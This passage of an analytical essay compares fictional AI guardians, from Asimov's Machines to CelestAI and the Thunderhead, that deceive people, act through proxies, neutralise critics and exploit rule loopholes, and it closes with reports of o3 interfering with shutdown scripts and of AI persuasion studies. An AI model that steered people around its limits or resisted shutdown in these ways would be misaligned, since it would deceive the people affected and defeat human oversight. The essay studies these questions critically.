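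The founders of the scythedom left a gap in the Thunderhead's vision around some atolls in the Marshall Islands, and for centuries it didn't know anything was there. Scythe Faraday, who trained Citra and Rowan, and a librarian named Munira find the gap when they notice a patch of ocean that no aircraft ever crosses. The Thunderhead has been following their research, so it learns of the gap too.

The two numbers are coordinates in those atolls. The agents and others go there and build from a set of plans, producing forty-two spaceships, according to SuperSummary's *The Toll*. Loriana Barchok quietly directs the work while Sykora, one of the kidnappers, presides over the parts that make him feel important. The builders also lay a fibre-optic cable to the edge of the gap, which gives the Thunderhead access to the place its makers had hidden from it.

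The Thunderhead has used people to see and act for it, much as a man whom a court has banned from a house might send his brother in to open the curtains. This obeys the letter of the restriction, because the machine never looked until somebody ran the cable, but it defeats the purpose, which was to keep something out of the machine's reach.

The ships are more consistent with the purpose of the clause about scythes. People who leave for other planets make room on Earth, so fewer people need to die, and the Thunderhead hasn't touched a scythe. Goddard recognizes the threat and attacks the launch.

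But the Thunderhead also collects the bodies of dead Tonists and replaces their minds so that they can serve as colonists. In a story in the companion volume *Gleanings* (2022), one colonist wakes up as Scythe Curie, who had gleaned herself on Endura. The Thunderhead doesn't choose who dies, but it now decides which of the gleaned will live again, which undoes part of the scythes' authority without acting against any of them. It also briefly takes over the body of Jerico Soberanis, a salvage captain, to learn something it needs to make the new minds that will run the ships. The rules evidently don't forbid this, although they forbid it to speak to Jerico, who is unsavory like everyone else.

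### The argument over restraint

The Thunderhead dislikes obeying the ban. It complains of having so much power and being "so impotent to wield it when it counts". Whenever it sees a corrupt scythe do something cruel, it makes rain fall somewhere in the world, because rain is the closest thing it has to tears.

The Thunderhead still defends the clause. It thinks people should be the heroes and the monsters of their own story, and that it would be a mistake to keep them from learning from the consequences of their actions. It also distinguishes freedom, which lets people grow, from permission, which people in authority use to encourage others to do evil. Its examples are rulers who permitted their subjects to hate or to kill.

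The argument about consequences treats humanity as one person who makes a mistake and learns from it. But Brahms killed the woman in Omaha, who had made no mistake and could learn nothing from her own death. The people who might learn from it can't vote scythes out or take them to court. The Thunderhead also can't easily rely on the distinction between freedom and permission, because Goddard's followers could reasonably take centuries of official silence for permission. Its best answer is that it has no choice about staying silent, which excuses the Thunderhead but doesn't justify the clause requiring that silence.

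BookishElf's *Thunderhead by Neal Shusterman* makes the opposite complaint, describing "a slow catastrophe it could stop with a sentence". This is true of the wire across the road and of the acid. It is less clearly true of Endura, where the Thunderhead had no power, though Goddard needed engineers to sabotage the island and the Thunderhead may have been able to see them at work. The Thunderhead also had fewer excuses for not intervening than Contact had for leaving Earth alone, because it had already taken charge of everything else.

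People eventually end Goddard's rule, which counts in the Thunderhead's favour. Citra broadcasts the evidence of what he did to the colonies, his followers desert him, and his second-in-command kills him. But Citra had been lying deadish at the bottom of the Atlantic for three years, and the Thunderhead arranged for a salvage crew to find her.

### Whether the clause did any good

The best evidence for the clause comes from the Thunderhead's attempts to make minds like itself. Several early versions of the intelligence meant for the ships say that humanity will worship them, or that they can do whatever they please. So even a designer as capable as the Thunderhead was not guaranteed to produce a well-meaning guardian. The people who first separated the scythes from the machine didn't have the access to its thoughts that readers of the second novel have, so refusing it the power to kill was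 sensible given what they knew. Even at its most devious, the Thunderhead never decides whom to glean.

But the clause also forbids it to speak, which this purpose didn't require. If it could have told the world council that Brahms was killing people as a favour to his friends, humans would still have decided every death, and it wouldn't have needed to send an eighteen-year-old under a car. According to LitCharts' *Scythe*, the first head of the scythes wrote that he hoped the Thunderhead would help them if they ever needed it, but the clause ruled out that help.

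A serious objection to letting the Thunderhead speak is that nearly everyone trusts it completely, so a scythe it criticised in public would be ruined, and after a few such cases the scythes would do as it wished. Allowing it to report only breaches of the scythes' own commandments, and only to their council, would reduce the danger. This would probably have caught Brahms, but it might have missed Goddard in the early years, when, as BookPage's interviewer points out, he was careful to break none of the commandments.

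The founders had another answer, which they hid in the atolls where the Thunderhead couldn't see it. Late in *The Toll*, Faraday sets it off. The diamonds in the scythes' rings break open and release ten diseases that will kill a random 5 per cent of the population every twenty years. A person has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each round, so the chance of surviving the next century's five rounds is

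0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

and people will live for about another 400 years on average. It is a grim arrangement, but neither a machine nor a scythe chooses the dead, so it serves the purpose of the clause better than the scythes ever did. Some of them stay on to give the sick a gentler death.

Greyson himself confronts the Thunderhead about the Tonists' bodies and what it did to Jerico. He accepts that the acts were necessary and that it is sorry, but says there must still be consequences. It protests that it broke none of its laws, and he replies, "No, but you broke mine." He tells it that it is unsavory to him and that he can no longer speak to it. The Thunderhead accepts this, and rain falls almost everywhere.

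## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The Thunderhead submits to Greyson's punishment, though none of its laws requires it to. Most of the other guardians don't give people that kind of power over them. The entry for the Machines is based on Susan Calvin's guess, which Asimov never confirms.

| Guardian | Rule or custom | What it blocks | Channel left open | Must people cooperate? | Is the steering hidden? | Who judges what is good | What stops it |
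|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Machines | First Law | Injuring people | Economic advice | Yes, managers carry out the plans | Yes | The Machines | Nothing known |
| Daneel and Giskard | First Law, later below the Zeroth | Injuring people, unless humanity needs it | Emotions, disguises, other people | Rarely | Yes | Mostly Daneel | Doubt destroys Giskard; nothing stops Daneel |
| The humanoids | Directive to serve, obey and guard | Injury, except to prevent worse | Free trials, credit, later brain surgery | Only until they sign | The aim is open, the prohibitions are not | The central brain | Nothing; the rebels fail |
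| The leadys | Ban on harming people | Killing | All news from the surface | Yes, by staying below | Yes, until people go up and look | The leadys | Inspection, but too late |
| The Minds | Custom | Conquest, compulsion, mind-reading | Temptation, shame, agents | Yes | Single operations are, the policy is not | Mostly the Minds | Disapproval, votes, their own doubts |
| CelestAI | Consent, no direct coercion | Forced uploading | Persuasion, gifts, a worsening world | Yes, once | The aim is open, many methods are not | CelestAI, from each person's values | Refusal, for one person at a time |
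| The Thunderhead | Ban on acting against scythes or speaking to unsavories | Warning or restraining scythes | Hints, officials, Greyson | Yes | Often | The Thunderhead, except on who dies | Its laws, and Greyson |

All these rules mainly restrict a guardian's methods, and none limits how much of human life it may rearrange by permitted ones. Each guardian also has a goal or duty about how things turn out, which gives it a reason to look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

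To get a result without force, a guardian has to predict what people will choose. CelestAI knows that David will want to rescue a pony from bullies. The leadys in Dick's story are much worse at this. Their leader admits that the soldiers' arrival caught them unprepared, and the Soviets had surprised them some months earlier. Both times the leadys sealed the Tubes. A guardian that predicts badly may have to fall back on cruder methods like this one, which works whatever people decide.

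The guardians also act through several channels, so closing one rarely ends their influence. The Thunderhead can't warn a scythe, but it runs the revival centres and can send out salvage crews. In *The Toll*, according to Horn Book's review, the Thunderhead has both Citra and Rowan brought up from the wreck of Endura and revived.

### The argument in premises

Together these features give a general argument:

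1. The guardian has a goal or duty about how people's lives turn out.
2. Its rule forbids certain methods but sets no limit on results.
3. Some method that the rule permits would bring about the result the guardian wants.
4. The guardian predicts people well enough to find that method.
5. It gives little weight to letting people choose for themselves.

Therefore, when people would otherwise choose something else, the guardian will steer them and keep its rule while doing so.

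The first four premises give the guardian an opportunity and a motive. Without the fifth, it might still decide to leave people alone.

CelestAI fits the argument best. It wants everyone in Equestria, its rule restricts only how people get there, and it tries to overcome their reluctance. The third premise fails only for people like the last man on Earth, whom no permitted method can persuade. The Machines also fit if Calvin is right. If Mackenzie is right, the fourth premise fails, because the Machines lack some of the knowledge they need and their errors are unintended.

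The third premise fails for Daneel and Giskard when it matters most. The First Law permits no action that is sure to stop Amadiro, so they adopt a law that permits one. The leadys face the same difficulty. They cannot end the war while obeying an order to fight it, so they disobey. Even a rule without gaps, then, may not restrain a determined guardian, which may rewrite or break the rule if its makers have left it able to.

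The humanoids satisfy the second premise too easily. Their directive forbids so little that once people have signed, the humanoids can give orders and have no need to steer anyone. The argument therefore applies to little beyond their first day in Two Rivers.

In the Culture, the fourth premise fails on Chel, with terrible results. The fifth also fails, because the Minds care about letting people choose. They leave Earth alone, let Linter stay there, and let millions of ships go their own way before the war. The fifth premise is weaker still for the Thunderhead, which thinks people should be responsible for their own history. It mostly gives hints that people could ignore, although the agents who followed its coordinates were too desperate to ignore them.

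If the fourth premise fails, people still have a guardian, but one that makes mistakes. They get more say over their lives only if the fifth premise fails, and a rule about methods doesn't change that.

### A guardian that may stand by

In Calvin's interpretation, the Machines protect themselves and push the Society's members aside because they have a duty to prevent harm. If the law only forbade harming humanity, a Machine could work out how much steel the world needed, report the figure and stop. It would have no reason to ruin Vrasayana, and the ban on harm would count against doing so.

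Without the duty to guard people, the humanoids would let Aurora cook. They would also fight for any general who ordered them to, although Sledge built them to prevent war. Giskard would have no duty to stop Amadiro, and Earth would become deadly within years instead of over a period of 150 years. The Thunderhead might revive anyone whose friends asked, but it would have no reason to arrange a warning about a wire that nobody knew to ask about. Such guardians would be more like very good tools, because people would have to notice dangers themselves and much would depend on who gave the orders.

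A robot that no longer has to prevent harm could still steer others. In "Little Lost Robot", the physicist Gerald Black loses his temper with one such robot, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among sixty-two identical-looking ordinary robots. Calvin tries to find it by dropping a weight towards a man in a chair, knowing that the ordinary robots must rush to save him, but Nestor 10 rushes too. She then tells the robots that electric cables lie between them and the man and will kill any robot that touches them. This time she expects only Nestor 10 to stay in its seat, but all sixty-three do.

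Nestor 10 had evidently been talking to the other robots the night before. One of them had argued that a robot that died on the way would save nobody, and that someone else might need it later. This reasonable argument kept sixty-two robots in their seats, which is what Nestor 10 needed. So a guardian can steer without having a duty to protect people. Its goal can come from a careless order, or from a drive like CelestAI's, which isn't specifically aimed at preventing harm.

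The duty is still more dangerous than most orders because a machine can never finish carrying it out. Nestor 10 would have fulfilled Black's order once it got away from Hyper Base. The humanoids will always have someone to protect from harm, and CelestAI has work to do as long as anyone remains outside Equestria.

### Where the guardians differ

The Machines, Daneel and the leadys hide that they are steering anybody. The humanoids and CelestAI announce what they want but keep quiet about what it will involve. The Culture admits that Contact interferes with other societies, but doesn't say which ones. Openness about a guardian's aim lets people object early, though it did little for Two Rivers, because nobody reading the humanoids' directive in the shop window could have guessed that a novel counted as harm.

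The guardians also differ in how they treat the purpose of their rules. The Thunderhead says it may not take action against the scythedom. Simon & Schuster's description of the second novel gives a broader ban, under which the Thunderhead can't interfere in the scythes' affairs and can only observe. Reviving Citra clearly breaks this broader ban but clearly complies with the narrower one. BookishElf says the Thunderhead wrote the ban for itself, and if so, it can't claim to have misunderstood what its makers meant.

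One way to tell whether a guardian respects its rules or exploits them is to see how it responds when people try to restrict it further. Calvin predicts that the Machines would obstruct Byerley's ban on the Society, even though the ban was meant to protect them. The humanoids operate on people who try to amend their directive. When Greyson cuts off contact with the Thunderhead, it accepts this on his word alone and doesn't look for a way around it. By this test the Thunderhead respects the limits people set, despite what it did at the atolls.

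People who find out that someone arranged their circumstances can try to stop it happening again, but altering people's minds can remove the knowledge they would need to object. The Machines ruined Villafranca's career, but he could still protest, and his protest is some of the best evidence for Calvin's theory. Franks could look at the valley and be furious. After their minds were altered, Sledge remembers nothing to complain about, and Vasilia no longer knows that Giskard reads minds.

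Only the Culture gives people a real right to leave. CelestAI gives them a right to refuse, which is weaker than it sounds. One contributor to TV Tropes points out that it will go on asking however often a person says no, and that a yes shouted in anger counts. Suppose it asks a man once a week, and each time there is one chance in a thousand that he loses his temper and agrees. Over twenty years it asks 1,040 times, so the chance that he agrees at least once is

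1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰ ≈ 0.65

He has to refuse every time, and CelestAI needs him to agree only once.

### Four amendments

People who lived under these guardians might try to repair the rules by requiring a guardian to explain itself truthfully when asked, forbidding it to act through people, forbidding it to influence its own critics, or limiting its total effect on human affairs. The next table lists the main thing each amendment would have blocked.

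| Guardian | Truthful explanation | No acting through people | No influencing critics | Limited total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Machines | The silence about the steel | All their planning | The removal of Society members | Planning the world economy |
| Daneel and Giskard | Little, since few know whom to ask | Seldon's work and the Second Foundation | The erasure of Vasilia's discovery | Poisoning Earth, and perhaps saving it |
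| The humanoids | The story of Sledge's tumour | Little | Operations on rebels | Taking over whole planets |
| The leadys | The fake war | Nothing | Sealing in people who learn the truth | The fake war |
| The Minds | Gurgeh's ignorance of his mission | Gurgeh's mission | Little | Bringing down Azad, and the disaster on Chel |
| CelestAI | Little | Recruiting through people like Greg | Luring away possible rivals | The emptying of Earth |
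| The Thunderhead | The unexplained coordinates | The warning through Greyson, the cable | Little | Most of its government |

**A duty to explain truthfully when asked** would have affected the leadys most. When Franks asks one of them for news of the surface, it tells him that the war continues. Under the amendment, the hoax would have ended as soon as an officer asked the right question. If the leadys' theory of hatred is correct, the war would then have started again. The leadys could still have sealed the Tubes, but with millions of angry prisoners inside.

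Byerley would have learned why there was too much steel, and a manager could have asked how much the Machine really wanted him to make. Most people would probably still have taken its advice. Gurgeh might still have gone to Azad if he had known the plan, because he loved the game. But Azad's officials could also have asked about it, and they would hardly have let him play.

Truthfulness constrains other guardians very little. CelestAI is allowed to tell the staff of Hanna's studio only what it believes to be true, but it still gets Lars to Equestria by choosing which truths to tell him and when. In the version printed in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), the humanoid honestly tells Underhill that his androids can't compete, but he can't do anything with the information. A duty to tell the truth would have exposed the humanoids' lie about Sledge's tumour only if someone had doubted it enough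 to ask.

The amendment also contradicts the ban on the Thunderhead speaking to scythes. If the duty to explain had taken priority, an honest scythe could have asked what Goddard was planning. That might have saved Endura, but it would also have made the Thunderhead, the most trusted voice in the world, the judge of every scythe.

A ban on acting through people, read strictly, would abolish the Machines, because they operate no factories themselves and depend on managers to carry out every plan. The world would be rid of their secret schemes but would also lose their protection against famine and war.

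A narrower version could forbid a guardian from using a person to do what its own rule forbids it to do. The Machines could have kept planning, but the Thunderhead couldn't have sent Greyson a hint about the wire, and Scythes Curie and Anastasia would probably have died on the road. Nor could it have spoken to the world through him later. Kirkus Reviews describes him trying to advise people whom the Thunderhead has abruptly stopped guiding, and they would have lost that advice too. Contact, which by custom doesn't conquer, couldn't have sent Gurgeh to bring down the empire of Azad, and its rulers would have gone on torturing people.

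The ban barely restricts the two groups of robots that do their own work. The humanoid in the shop tells Underhill that the Institute needs no human service and employs no human salesmen, and the leadys forge their own news. CelestAI could still persuade each player through a PonyPad. The amendment restricts the humanoids far less than it restricts the Thunderhead, which has kept more of its rule's purpose than most.

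A ban on influencing critics protects the people most likely to notice a guardian's mistakes. Under such a ban, the humanoids could not have operated on Sledge or Forester, and Vasilia would have remembered her discovery. Giskard could still have stopped Amadiro, because Amadiro's quarrel was with Earth, not Giskard.

A machine that plans the whole economy can't avoid affecting the businesses of people who dislike it, and if it spared them, everyone would claim to be a critic. So the ban would have to forbid a guardian from singling out critics. That would have protected the members of the Society for Humanity, but not Underhill, because the humanoids undersell every android dealer.

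Guardians would strongly resist this amendment, because they regard their critics as a danger to everyone else. Stoddard says that "The Evitable Conflict" in effect treats the Society's members as parasites whom the Machines must neutralise humanely. Byerley thinks the members want to bring back the struggle for power that the Machines ended. If he is right, leaving them alone could lead to far more deaths than removing them. Under the amendment, CelestAI would also have had to leave rival programmers alone, including the one whose AI planned to release the plague of smiles.

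The Thunderhead already has a rule somewhat like this, because the scythedom is the one institution outside its authority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Neal Shusterman blurs the line between ‘real’ and digital life* mentions one result, a horrific clash between Tonists and scythes that the Thunderhead can't prevent. Even so, of the four amendments, this one blocks the worst abuses while interfering least with ordinary help. Its main weakness is that a guardian can act before anyone becomes a critic. CelestAI gave David a pony to love before he had any complaint, and he never complained.

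A limit on total effect is the only one of the four rules based on effects, and the only one that covers every kind of steering. It would have stopped the humanoids after a few shops and CelestAI after a few thousand uploads. It would also have barred much ordinary help, such as CelestAI saving most of the dying and the Thunderhead running the hospitals for everyone.

The people writing the limit would have to decide which effects count. Suppose a guardian may change at most 100 lives a year. If only the people it deals with directly count, Giskard may adjust the mind of one wavering council member and so decide whether a planet pays for emigration. If people affected later also count, warning a village of 300 about a flood breaks the rule.

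They would also need a standard for what would have happened otherwise. If they compared the world with how it was yesterday, changes that people made themselves would count toward the limit, and a guardian could stay within it by preventing them. If they compared it with a world in which the guardian had never existed, the Thunderhead would be far over the limit at once, and could get back under it only by letting people start dying of illness again.

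The most sensible comparison is with what would happen if the guardian did nothing from now on. By this standard, the leadys would have been allowed to stop fighting, since that only means doing nothing, but not to fake eight years of news. That seems fair. But somebody has to forecast what would happen without the guardian, and usually only the guardian could make that forecast.

The same standard would forbid Giskard to stop Amadiro, because saving Earth from becoming deadly would be an enormous effect. An exception for preventing disasters would allow the rescue. It would also allow what the Machines did to the Society, if the Machines believed, as Calvin does, that their loss would be a disaster.

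## Where the stories mislead

Francisco Villafranca lost his post on the Mexican Canal because Asimov needed a suspicious accident. Everything else the seven guardians do also happens because a writer chose it, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. A doctor can learn a little about a disease from seven patients because nobody invented their symptoms, but seven stories about steering mainly show that several writers thought it would make a good story.

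Suppose a thousand guardians existed and ten of them found a way round their rule. A novelist would write about one of the ten, since a guardian that keeps its rule and leaves people alone gives her no plot. She would write much the same book if 990 had found a way round, so readers can't learn from it how common steering is among guardians.

### Events that never happened

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake generalization from fictional evidence. According to LessWrong, the phrase comes from a talk he gave in 2003, and he explained the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people usually answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Few of them believed these things would happen, but they seemed to treat the films as events on another planet much like Earth that they could learn from.

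Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone once argued that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional person's record.

He also objects that a novelist can't express uncertainty in a story. A forecaster may give 30 per cent to one outcome and 20 to another, but a novelist has to give the hero one particular weapon. Each detail makes the story more vivid and less likely to come true. Starting from a story also skips most of the work of forecasting, which is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He measures that work in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If a scenario as specific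 as *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to pick out, 98 bits are needed just to get it onto a shortlist of four.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a related problem five years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, he argues, we will overrate the futures that make good stories. He calls this error good-story bias. His example is a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Hardly anyone makes such films because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, but he thinks this ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes beat an army of robots. Bostrom presents the bias as a supposition and cites no measurement of it. If it exists, he says, we should believe a little more in boring possibilities and a little less in exciting ones.

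Stories about subtle guardians leave out the dullest possibilities, such as a machine that gives good advice on average and that people ignore about half the time, even though a computer that gives advice is already duller than a robot army. These stories also attract readers who want prophecy. Deseret News (2026), for example, retells "The Evitable Conflict" in an article on AI and credits Asimov with seeing past the machines of his day to the long-term future.

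### The case for fiction

Philosophers often use invented cases, such as the runaway trolley. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that science also departs from the facts in order to understand them. Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, calls thought experiments scientific fictions and literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments". On this view, Asimov did with the First Law roughly what a physicist does with a frictionless plane. He removed complications, such as robots with bad motives, to see what the rest would do.

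*The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) goes further and argues that a story can do things a bare thought experiment can't. In the usual trolley case, most people agree to sacrifice one person to save five and feel very little about it. The paper compares this with an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which the leaders of a fleet suspect that one of their ships is helping the enemy track them. They destroy it with 1,345 passengers aboard, and 47,973 other people live. Afterwards the president keeps a piece of paper with the ship's name on her desk. The choice resembles the trolley case, but viewers have spent an hour with the people who must make it, so they have a better idea of the harm it does.

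In *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, Borstner and Todorović reject Elgin's comparison because a good experiment keeps out whatever might distort the result, and fiction is full of such things. They therefore expect a story to bias its readers more than a thought experiment would. For example, we feel sorry for Villafranca because everyone calls him a liar, and that makes Calvin's theory easier to believe.

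De Smedt and De Cruz could answer that thought experiments are also open to bias. They cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that professional philosophers judged trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. But they also describe an experiment that supports their critics. Marsh and colleagues gave people stories containing invented facts, and some readers later claimed to have known those facts before reading the story.

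The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* distinguishes an imagined scenario from the narrative that puts it in people's minds. We can often test a guardian scenario apart from its story. The arithmetic the Machines use to allow for disobedient managers is correct outside Asimov's fiction. The deception by Dick's leadys is also plausible, because people who get all their news from one source can't check it against another. But our only reason to think Giskard could adjust people's feelings is that Asimov wrote that he could.

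A scenario that survives this treatment can refute a general claim. If an engineer says that a machine forbidden to injure or command people can't end up running their affairs, the Machines are a good reply, because they show how it could happen without the machine breaking the rule, though not how likely it is.

### What the author guarantees

Asimov's Machines mean well because Asimov built them on the First Law. Byerley's evidence is that opponents of the Machines keep losing their jobs and the Machines won't say why. Without that guarantee, the same evidence would also fit a company that had secretly designed its product to ruin its critics, or a fault that nobody understood. Calvin hardly considers either possibility. Readers tend to follow her and argue about whether it is acceptable for a kind machine to deceive people. That is a good question, but in real life somebody would first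 have to establish that the machine was kind.

The guarantee that the machine is benevolent also makes steering look more acceptable than it would to someone who had to judge it without that guarantee. Shusterman is the most candid of these writers, because his Thunderhead tries to make other minds like itself and several turn out to be arrogant or worse.

### Plans that work the first time

In "All the Troubles of the World", Multivac has to foresee every step from the arrest of Joseph Manners to his son's hand on the lever. Suppose the plan depended on eight predictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right:

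0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Multivac would fail more often than not. To succeed nine times in ten, it would need to be right about 99 per cent of the time at every step. Asimov lets it almost succeed at the first attempt, because the story would end too soon if the boy caught the wrong bus. Unusually, Banks has a very clever guardian get an intervention badly wrong, on Chel.

People's lives seem hard to predict, even with a great deal of data. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams data that an American study had collected on several thousand families since their children were born. The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades. The best entry accounted for about a fifth of the variation in grades and much less of the variation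 in several other outcomes. It did only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts about each family.

That contest is not a fair test of a guardian, because a guardian could watch people every day instead of relying on old surveys. It can also correct its course, as CelestAI does with James. The Machines deal with whole industries, where individual surprises tend to cancel out. So the stories exaggerate most when a long plan depends on what one person will do, and much less when the guardian can try again or only has to predict average behavior.

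### No second opinion

When officials doubted Villafranca's work, they ran his data through the same Machine again. If a competitor had sold a rival Machine, they could have compared the two answers, which might have cleared him. Almost none of the guardians has a competitor. One brain controls every humanoid, CelestAI destroys or recruits possible rivals, and the Thunderhead has replaced all governments. A single guardian makes a story simpler because readers have to learn only one character's motives.

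A manager today can ask systems from several companies the same question. This would make a secret campaign of false answers harder, though perhaps not as hard as it seems, because companies train their systems on much of the same text and the systems may share mistakes. Competition can also push companies to make a product more persuasive. The Culture has many Minds, and most are restrained by the disapproval of the others, but this hardly helps the Azadians.

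### Rules that never slip

CelestAI has enormous power and strongly wants the last man on Earth to say yes, but it keeps its consent rule until he dies. A writer needs the rule to hold, because a machine that sometimes broke it would be a less interesting character. Readers who learn about rules from such stories will look for loopholes and may overlook the more ordinary danger that a machine won't keep the rule at all. Dick's leadys are a partial exception, since they ignore the order to fight.

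### Someone always works it out

Readers have to find out about the steering, and the quickest way is for a clever character to explain it. Othman explains what Multivac was doing, a leady lectures Franks on the history of hatred, and the drone tells Gurgeh that he was a piece in a larger game. Without Calvin's explanation, "The Evitable Conflict" would read as an account of unrelated problems with steel, iodine, mercury and a canal.

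The stories give the impression that hidden steering eventually comes to light, but a successful case might leave only a few odd accidents and a man protesting that he had followed instructions. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" also makes a guess sound like a finding. Susan Calvin has no proof, but she speaks last and with great confidence, and readers find an explanation that ties up every loose end more satisfying than "we don't know."

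### Towns that never hold a meeting

By the time the humanoids open their shop in Two Rivers, they have taken over many other planets. Yet the bank apparently doesn't ask what happened to the banks there, nobody writes to a cousin on one of those planets, and the town council doesn't meet. Williamson may have been right that a town can lose its economy faster than its officials can act, but the humanoids have been spreading for decades, and some government would surely have sent someone to investigate in that time.

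People do adapt in some of the stories, and this can change the outcome. Multivac's plan, for example, fails because of the record that officials had made it keep. But the stories leave out most of the ways people respond when a new machine causes trouble, such as lawsuits, insurance claims, strikes and inspections. Those responses might stop only the guardian, or they might stop useful help as well. Plots tend to skip them because they are slow and rather boring.

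### How a film changed the steering into a revolt

The 2004 film *I, Robot* reworks this material to hold a large audience for two hours. Jeff Vintar wrote the original screenplay, *Hardwired*, as a murder mystery unrelated to Asimov, and the film-makers later added Asimov's title and some of his characters. Will Smith plays Del Spooner, a Chicago detective in 2035 who distrusts robots. V.I.K.I., the central computer at U.S. Robotics, fills the role of the Machines. It has reached nearly the same conclusion that Calvin attributes to them, that people wage war and poison the Earth, so a machine that must protect humanity has to take charge.

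But V.I.K.I. acts on it by sending thousands of robots into the streets to order people indoors. The robots injure or kill those who resist. A red light in each robot's chest shows when V.I.K.I. is controlling it. Spooner, Calvin and a friendly robot named Sonny fight their way to the computer and destroy it.

A robot revolt is easier to film than a manager receiving a slightly wrong production figure. V.I.K.I.'s revolt in the film *I, Robot* begins at a definite moment, its soldiers are easy to recognise, and three brave people can end it in one evening. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley could not say when the Machines took over, and destroying one would wreck the economy he is trying to protect.

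According to EBSCO's guide to Asimov's book, the film offended his fans by flouting the Three Laws. The objection is fair, although Asimov had already allowed robots to injure people for humanity's sake in *Robots and Empire*. The film makes a greater change to the method, giving what hidden steering it keeps to a human, the roboticist Alfred Lanning. Lanning, whom V.I.K.I. is watching, arranges his own death so that Spooner will investigate it, and leaves him a trail of clues. Audiences are meant to admire Lanning for this.

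### Lem's two verdicts

Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist who wrote *Solaris*, disliked much American science fiction but praised "The Evitable Conflict". In *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), his study of the genre, he considered the story's central theme valuable both factually and for thinking about the future. He was much more critical of the Three Laws, complaining in his essay "Robots in Science Fiction" that they give a false picture of what is possible. He thought Asimov had merely reversed the old tale of the evil artificial man by having engineers condemn the robot to eternal goodness. Lem held that an intelligent being can change its own programme to suit goals it sets itself, so a robot that was certain to remain harmless would have to be rather stupid.

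Even if the Laws are impossible to build, the story could still be right that people who rely on a planning machine will gradually stop making the decisions themselves. That would happen with an ordinary program that obeyed no Laws, so long as its advice was good enough. Lem's argument against the Laws is weaker, because people can change many of their habits and still find some acts unthinkable, and perhaps a machine could too.

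Zebrowski (2021) argues in *Artificial instinct* that Asimov's Laws have done real damage by narrowing what scholars of AI ethics think about. She counts at least eighteen pages on them in *Moral Machines*, a standard book on the subject, and thirteen mentions across nine chapters of the 2012 collection *Robot Ethics*. In 2010 a group of well-known researchers drew up principles for regulating robots and began by listing the Laws, then set them aside as unrealistic. Zebrowski admits that she has also cited them to dismiss them.

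Zebrowski would rather start from Lem's robots, which lie, sulk and philosophise. In "Trurl's Machine", a computer insists that two and two make seven and, when its builder corrects it, pulls itself out of its foundations and chases him. Zebrowski argues that anyone who sets out to build a humanlike mind should expect humanlike faults. This is a useful corrective to Asimov's Silver, who tells Byerley that the Machines can't be wrong. But Lem's computer is also fictional, so if the problem is that Asimov's robots have shaped our thinking too much, Lem's can only partly correct it.

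### How actual systems keep their rules

Unlike U.S. Robots, companies that make language models, the AI behind chatbots, mostly have to train them to behave. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The company then trains it further with examples and ratings of its answers, until it usually follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This training gives the model a strong tendency to behave as intended, but the company has to run tests to find out how strong that tendency is.

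In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. It gave several models a series of simple mathematical problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. When the models had no instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, for instance by rewriting it. With an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100. It may simply have learned in training that finishing tasks is rewarded, which would explain its behaviour without the motive of protecting humanity that Calvin attributes to the Machines.

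These figures depend heavily on the wording of the test, and the models are now old, but newer ones can have similar trouble. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In the company's tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people had set on what it was allowed to do.

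A system that kept its rules perfectly while defeating their purpose, as CelestAI does with Hanna's, would still be better than one that sometimes ignores its limits. For the second kind, closing loopholes is only part of the job. The episode also shows an institution adapting, which the stories seldom do. The company tested its own machine, disliked the result and held it back. However, the company was judging itself, and outsiders know about the episode mainly through the press.

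### Measured persuasion

The stories are more accurate about influence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are more convincing evidence than questionnaire answers would be, because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

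An earlier study with the same lead author, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), examined how such persuasion works in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and instructing it to use a good technique increased it by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The most effective models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

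CelestAI persuades David by studying him until it knows exactly which pony he will fall in love with. That makes far better fiction than what worked in experiments, where machines won people over by giving them a great many facts, some of them wrong. The experiments involved short conversations and CelestAI had months, so the finding doesn't rule out a more capable system persuading as CelestAI does. But it suggests that a guardian with no private knowledge of anyone would already have a powerful way to influence people through ordinary conversation.

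Both studies measured how well a system can persuade when people set it the task, not whether it would start steering people without being told to. A canvasser also asks openly for a donation, so people can be on their guard.

### Whether the stories affect the machines

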